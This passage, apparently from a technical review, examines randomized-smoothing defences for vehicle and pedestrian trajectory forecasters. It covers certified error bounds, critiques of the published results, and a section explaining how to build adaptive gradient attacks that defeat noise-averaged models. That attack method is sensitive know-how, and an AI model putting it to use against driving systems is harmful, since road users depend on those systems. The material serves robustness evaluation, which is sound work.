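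They certify a total perturbation of 0.1 metres. Spread evenly over nine positions, that is 3.3 centimetres each, one thirtieth of the 1-metre bound in the attacks on cars. These are the results of the 2024 version for three forecasters, where certified FDE is the distance from the true final position to the farthest point of the box:

| Forecaster | FDE, original (m) | FDE, smoothed (m) | Certified FDE (m) |
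|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 |

Smoothing raised the ordinary error by only 2 to 8 per cent, but the boxes are large for such a small perturbation. When the noise was set to give an FDE of 1.21 metres, half the diagonal of the final box was 0.76 metres for AutoBot and 1.1 metres for D-Pool.

Simple forecasters give a sense of scale because their worst cases can be calculated exactly. For the same perturbation, repeating the last step gives a final box with a half-diagonal of 2.5 metres. Extending a straight line fitted to all nine positions gives 0.3 metres, but would miss every turn. The certified networks fall between these two values.

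The boxes would be hard for a planner to use in a crowd. For smoothed EqMotion, the forecast path collided with a neighbour's recorded path in 10.6 per cent of cases, but a neighbour was inside the box in 57 per cent of cases. When Bahari and colleagues added noise to everyone's track, so that the certificate covered perturbations of the whole scene, the box's half-diagonal grew from 0.99 to 1.21 metres at the same FDE.

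The denoiser makes a large difference. The 2024 version uses a Wiener filter, a standard statistical method for separating a signal from noise, which reduced the half-diagonal from 1.20 to 0.78 metres at an FDE of 1.2 metres. A moving average removed random noise nearly as well, leaving 0.29 of the original 0.40 metres, compared with 0.26 for the Wiener filter. A filter can be part of a certified system because the proof covers everything between the noise and the output. However, the filter's success against random noise doesn't show that it would stop a chosen perturbation by itself.

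The 2025 version replaces the Wiener filter with a diffusion model trained on tracks. According to Bahari and colleagues' conference slides, it first estimates how many denoising steps a track needs and then applies them. When a forecaster produced several candidate paths, the earlier algorithm kept the one closest to the true future, which is unknown while the car is driving. The 2025 version certifies every candidate and uses the true future only to choose which to score.

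The proof assumes exact percentiles, but 100 samples give only estimates. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by choosing a sample extreme enough to lie beyond the true percentile with high probability. The pseudo-code in the 2024 version has no such correction. At the lowest noise level, 0.08 metres, the upper limit is the 89th percentile. To be 99.9 per cent sure of covering it, a tester would have to take the 99th of 100 sorted forecasts, and that confidence applies to only one side of one coordinate. The published boxes are therefore best read as estimates of the guaranteed boxes, which would be larger.

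### Certifying that a forecast is close enough

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026; not the team that tested the moving average) certifies closeness to the true path instead of a box. A forecast is safe if its error is below a threshold $s$, and $p$ is the share of noisy copies that produce a safe forecast. If $p$ exceeds one half, then for any perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, at least half of the noisy copies still produce a safe forecast. The certificates account for sampling error because they use a cautious estimate of $p$ from 10,000 copies.

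This calculation needs the recorded future, so it can test a forecaster but can't run in a car. It also concerns the share of safe forecasts, not the path the system finally outputs, which the algorithm checks only on the unperturbed track.

The threshold is generous. On ETH/UCY, a set of pedestrian recordings, it is an ADE of 2 metres for the best of 20 candidates, while the four unsmoothed forecasters have errors of 0.21 to 0.29 metres. If a pedestrian walks in a straight line, a forecast that they will stand still has an ADE of 2.6 metres for every metre per second of walking speed. That forecast would count as safe for anyone walking slower than 0.77 m/s, including someone stepping slowly into the road.

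To aggregate the forecasts, Zhang, Jin and colleagues sort them into 20 clusters and return the most central path of each. This avoids a known fault of averaging, which can turn a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right into one that goes through it. They use no denoiser. These are the best-of-20 errors on ETH/UCY:

| Forecaster | No smoothing (m) | Noise of 0.1 m | Noise of 0.4 m | Noise of 1 m |
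|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| AgentFormer | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| MID | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| MemoNet | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Some of these improvements look suspicious. A pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s moves about half a metre between frames, so adding 1 metre of noise to every position hides most of the movement, yet Trajectron++ became slightly more accurate. The comparison favours the smoothed forecasters because their 20 paths come from clustering 200,000 forecasts, whereas the original models' 20 paths are random draws. Clustering produces well-spread paths, which do better under best-of-20 scoring.

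With noise of 1 metre, 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 3.2 metres. That would cover a shift of 1 metre at each of the eight observed positions, which has a Euclidean length of 2.83 metres. Large certificates are therefore possible, but only with heavy noise and a loose definition of safety. The radius also limits the combined perturbation of all tracks in the scene. If an attacker perturbs the tracks of a pedestrian and three neighbours equally, the guarantee covers a perturbation of only half the radius on each track. The paper's definition of robustness would allow the full radius on each track, which is more than its theorem proves.

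Zhang, Jin and colleagues also certify the whole set of possible forecasts instead of the best of 20. In practice this requires 99 per cent of the sampled paths to be safe. For one pedestrian, with noise of 0.3 metres and a 2-metre threshold, Trajectron++ and MID each reached a certified radius of 0.73 metres, about the maximum possible with the test's 1,000 noisy copies. AgentFormer and MemoNet got no certificate at that threshold, but reached 0.25 and 0.17 metres when it was raised to 3 metres. These results come from a few selected tracks, so they don't show how often the method would work.

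### How to attack a noise-averaged model

Beyond the certified radius, the smoothed model may still be robust, and only an attack can test that. The attack has to target the aggregated output. For a forecaster that averages its noisy forecasts, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \text{ADE}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(X+\delta+\eta_i),\ Y\Big).$$

At each step of PGD, the attacker draws $m$ noise vectors, runs the forecaster on the $m$ noisy copies of the input, averages the forecasts, and computes the gradient of that average's error with respect to $\delta$.

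EOT in its usual form averages the errors instead of the forecasts, which suits a system that makes one random draw per prediction. Suppose a perturbation moves half of the noisy forecasts 3 metres to the left of the true position and half 3 metres to the right. The average error is 3 metres, so an attacker using EOT would count the perturbation as a success, even though the averaged forecast is exactly right.

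Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, attacked smoothed image classifiers by averaging the class probabilities over the noise and then computing the loss, instead of averaging the losses. They report that Cohen and colleagues had found attacks on the averaged loss ineffective. The new attack improved with more noise samples up to about 128 per step and hardly at all beyond that. For a small forecaster, 100 steps with 128 samples each would still be quick.

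Another version of the attack needs no gradients from the network. It weights each noisy output by the noise that produced it, which gives an estimate of the smoothed model's gradient that is correct on average. This attack was quite weak when tested, probably because the estimates vary so much. The failure of a gradient-free attack that relies on this estimate is therefore poor evidence that a smoothed model is robust.

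In median smoothing, the gradient of the sample median comes only from the middle forecast, so it changes abruptly whenever a different forecast becomes the median. An attacker can instead follow the gradient of the average and measure success on the median, which is BPDA with the average as the stand-in.

Salman and colleagues also trained networks on the perturbations the attack found. This raised the share of images they could certify against perturbations of length up to 0.5 from 49 to 56 per cent on ImageNet and from 43 to 58 per cent on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training of the network without noise gave noticeably worse certificates.

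### Smoothed vehicle forecasters under attack

Bahari and colleagues tested pedestrian forecasts against small perturbations. The 2026 study by Schumann and colleagues is closer to the attacks on cars described in the earlier sections. It reports measured errors but does not compute a certificate, and the 20 noisy forecasts it averages are too few to support a strong one.

The experiments cover two forecasters, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, and two datasets. L-GAP contains left turns in a driving simulator, and rounD contains real traffic at German roundabouts. The defence adds noise either to the car's positions or to its control inputs, which the attack also perturbs. Control noise accumulates into a smooth path and is scaled so that the final displacement is about the same as with position noise.

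The type of noise matters because forecasters use speed. At ten frames per second, position noise of 0.25 metres makes the apparent speed between frames vary by about 3.5 m/s. Control noise of the equivalent size, over a history of twelve frames, changes the final speed by about 0.4 m/s. These are some of the results with noise of 0.25 metres:

| Forecaster, data and smoothing | ADE, no attack (m) | ADE, attack with 1-metre bound (m) |
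|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP, none | 0.473 | 2.057 |
| Position noise | 0.471 | 2.020 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP, none | 1.169 | 2.952 |
| Control noise | 1.164 | 1.428 |
| Trajectron++, rounD, none | 0.116 | 6.335 |
| Position noise | 0.341 | 2.708 |
| Control noise, also in training | 0.376 | 1.104 |
| ADAPT, rounD, none | 0.537 | 0.747 |
| Control noise | 0.494 | 0.569 |

The largest improvement is for Trajectron++ on rounD, where smoothing during both training and use cut the error under attack by 83 per cent. The smoothing also more than tripled the error on ordinary tracks, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that accuracy doesn't suffer. This defence lowers the average error only if more than about 5 per cent of forecasts are under attack, by the calculation used earlier for the moving average.

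Trajectron++ was unusually vulnerable to attack. A perturbation of at most 25 centimetres raised its error from 0.116 to 4.989 metres, while ADAPT's rose only from 0.537 to 0.655 metres. At a 1-metre bound, undefended ADAPT had a lower error than Trajectron++ with any of the twelve kinds of smoothing, so on these data the choice of forecaster mattered at least as much as the defence.

A simple model shows how averaging can reduce the error from such a weakness but make ordinary forecasts worse. Suppose a forecaster is wrong by 6 metres whenever the newest offset exceeds 0.2 metres, and otherwise exact. With noise of 0.25 metres, 21 per cent of the copies of an unperturbed track exceed that threshold, so the averaged forecast is wrong by 1.3 metres. If an attacker shifts the offset by 0.25 metres, 58 per cent of the copies exceed it, and the error is 3.5 metres instead of 6. The median forecast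 would stay exact on the unperturbed track but would be wrong by the full 6 metres under attack.

Part of the loss of accuracy may come from using only 20 samples. For the forecaster that repeats the last step, position noise of 0.25 metres leaves a random error of about 0.3 metres in the average forecast displacement, in each direction. More samples would reduce this random error, but they can't remove the kind of error in the previous example.

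Schumann and colleagues report that each forecaster has a setting that lowered the error in every attacked test. However, they identified these settings from the same results, and the best type of noise differs, with position noise suiting Trajectron++ and control noise suiting ADAPT. Across all their settings, smoothing lowered the error under attack in 56 of 108 comparisons and raised it in 52. On rounD, position noise of 0.25 metres more than doubled ADAPT's error under the 1-metre attack, from 0.747 to 1.644 metres. A designer who picked a setting without testing it on their own forecaster could easily increase its error.

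### Was the attack adaptive?

The paper defines the attack's objective as the error of the prediction model, but doesn't make clear whether that model is the original forecaster or the smoothed one. It also doesn't mention averaging gradients over the noise. If the search used the original forecaster, the attack was static. If it followed the gradient of a single noisy copy at each step, the attack was adaptive but inefficient. If it followed the gradient through the average of all 20 forecasts, it was close to the attack of Salman and colleagues. The published code could show which method was used.

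The attack appears to have missed the worst case in some tests. For ADAPT on L-GAP with control noise of 0.25 metres, the error was 1.509 metres at a bound of 0.25 metres, 1.558 at 0.5 and 1.428 at 1. An optimal attack on a fixed objective can't do worse when the bound grows. Schumann and colleagues interpret the small change in error from the smallest bound to the largest as a sign that smoothing makes the forecaster less sensitive to the size of the attack. (They give the change as −0.81 metres, but their table implies −0.08.) It could equally mean that the search got worse as the region grew.

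Another row is harder to explain as robustness. With position noise of 1 metre, the same forecaster had an error of 6.576 metres on ordinary tracks and 5.716 metres under the 1-metre attack, so the attacker would have done more damage by leaving the track unchanged. This might well happen if the perturbations were computed for the unsmoothed forecaster, because noise that heavy changes which directions are harmful.

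Factors other than a static attack could explain this. The search includes a penalty that depends on the position limit, so it may not maximise quite the same quantity at each bound. Random draws also make both the search and the final error vary. Even the undefended ADAPT's error falls slightly on rounD, from 0.655 to 0.654 metres, when the bound doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

The decreases don't show that smoothing fails, either. If the true error in the first example were 1.558 metres, the highest value in its row, it would still be 47 per cent below the undefended 2.952. The true worst case could be higher, but we can't tell from these results by how much. A first improvement would be to start each search from the most harmful perturbation found at the smaller bound, score every candidate on the same large set of noise draws, and keep the worst result. The measured error could then no longer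 fall as the bound grows. The search should also follow the gradient of the averaged forecast, with enough draws that adding more no longer raises the error.
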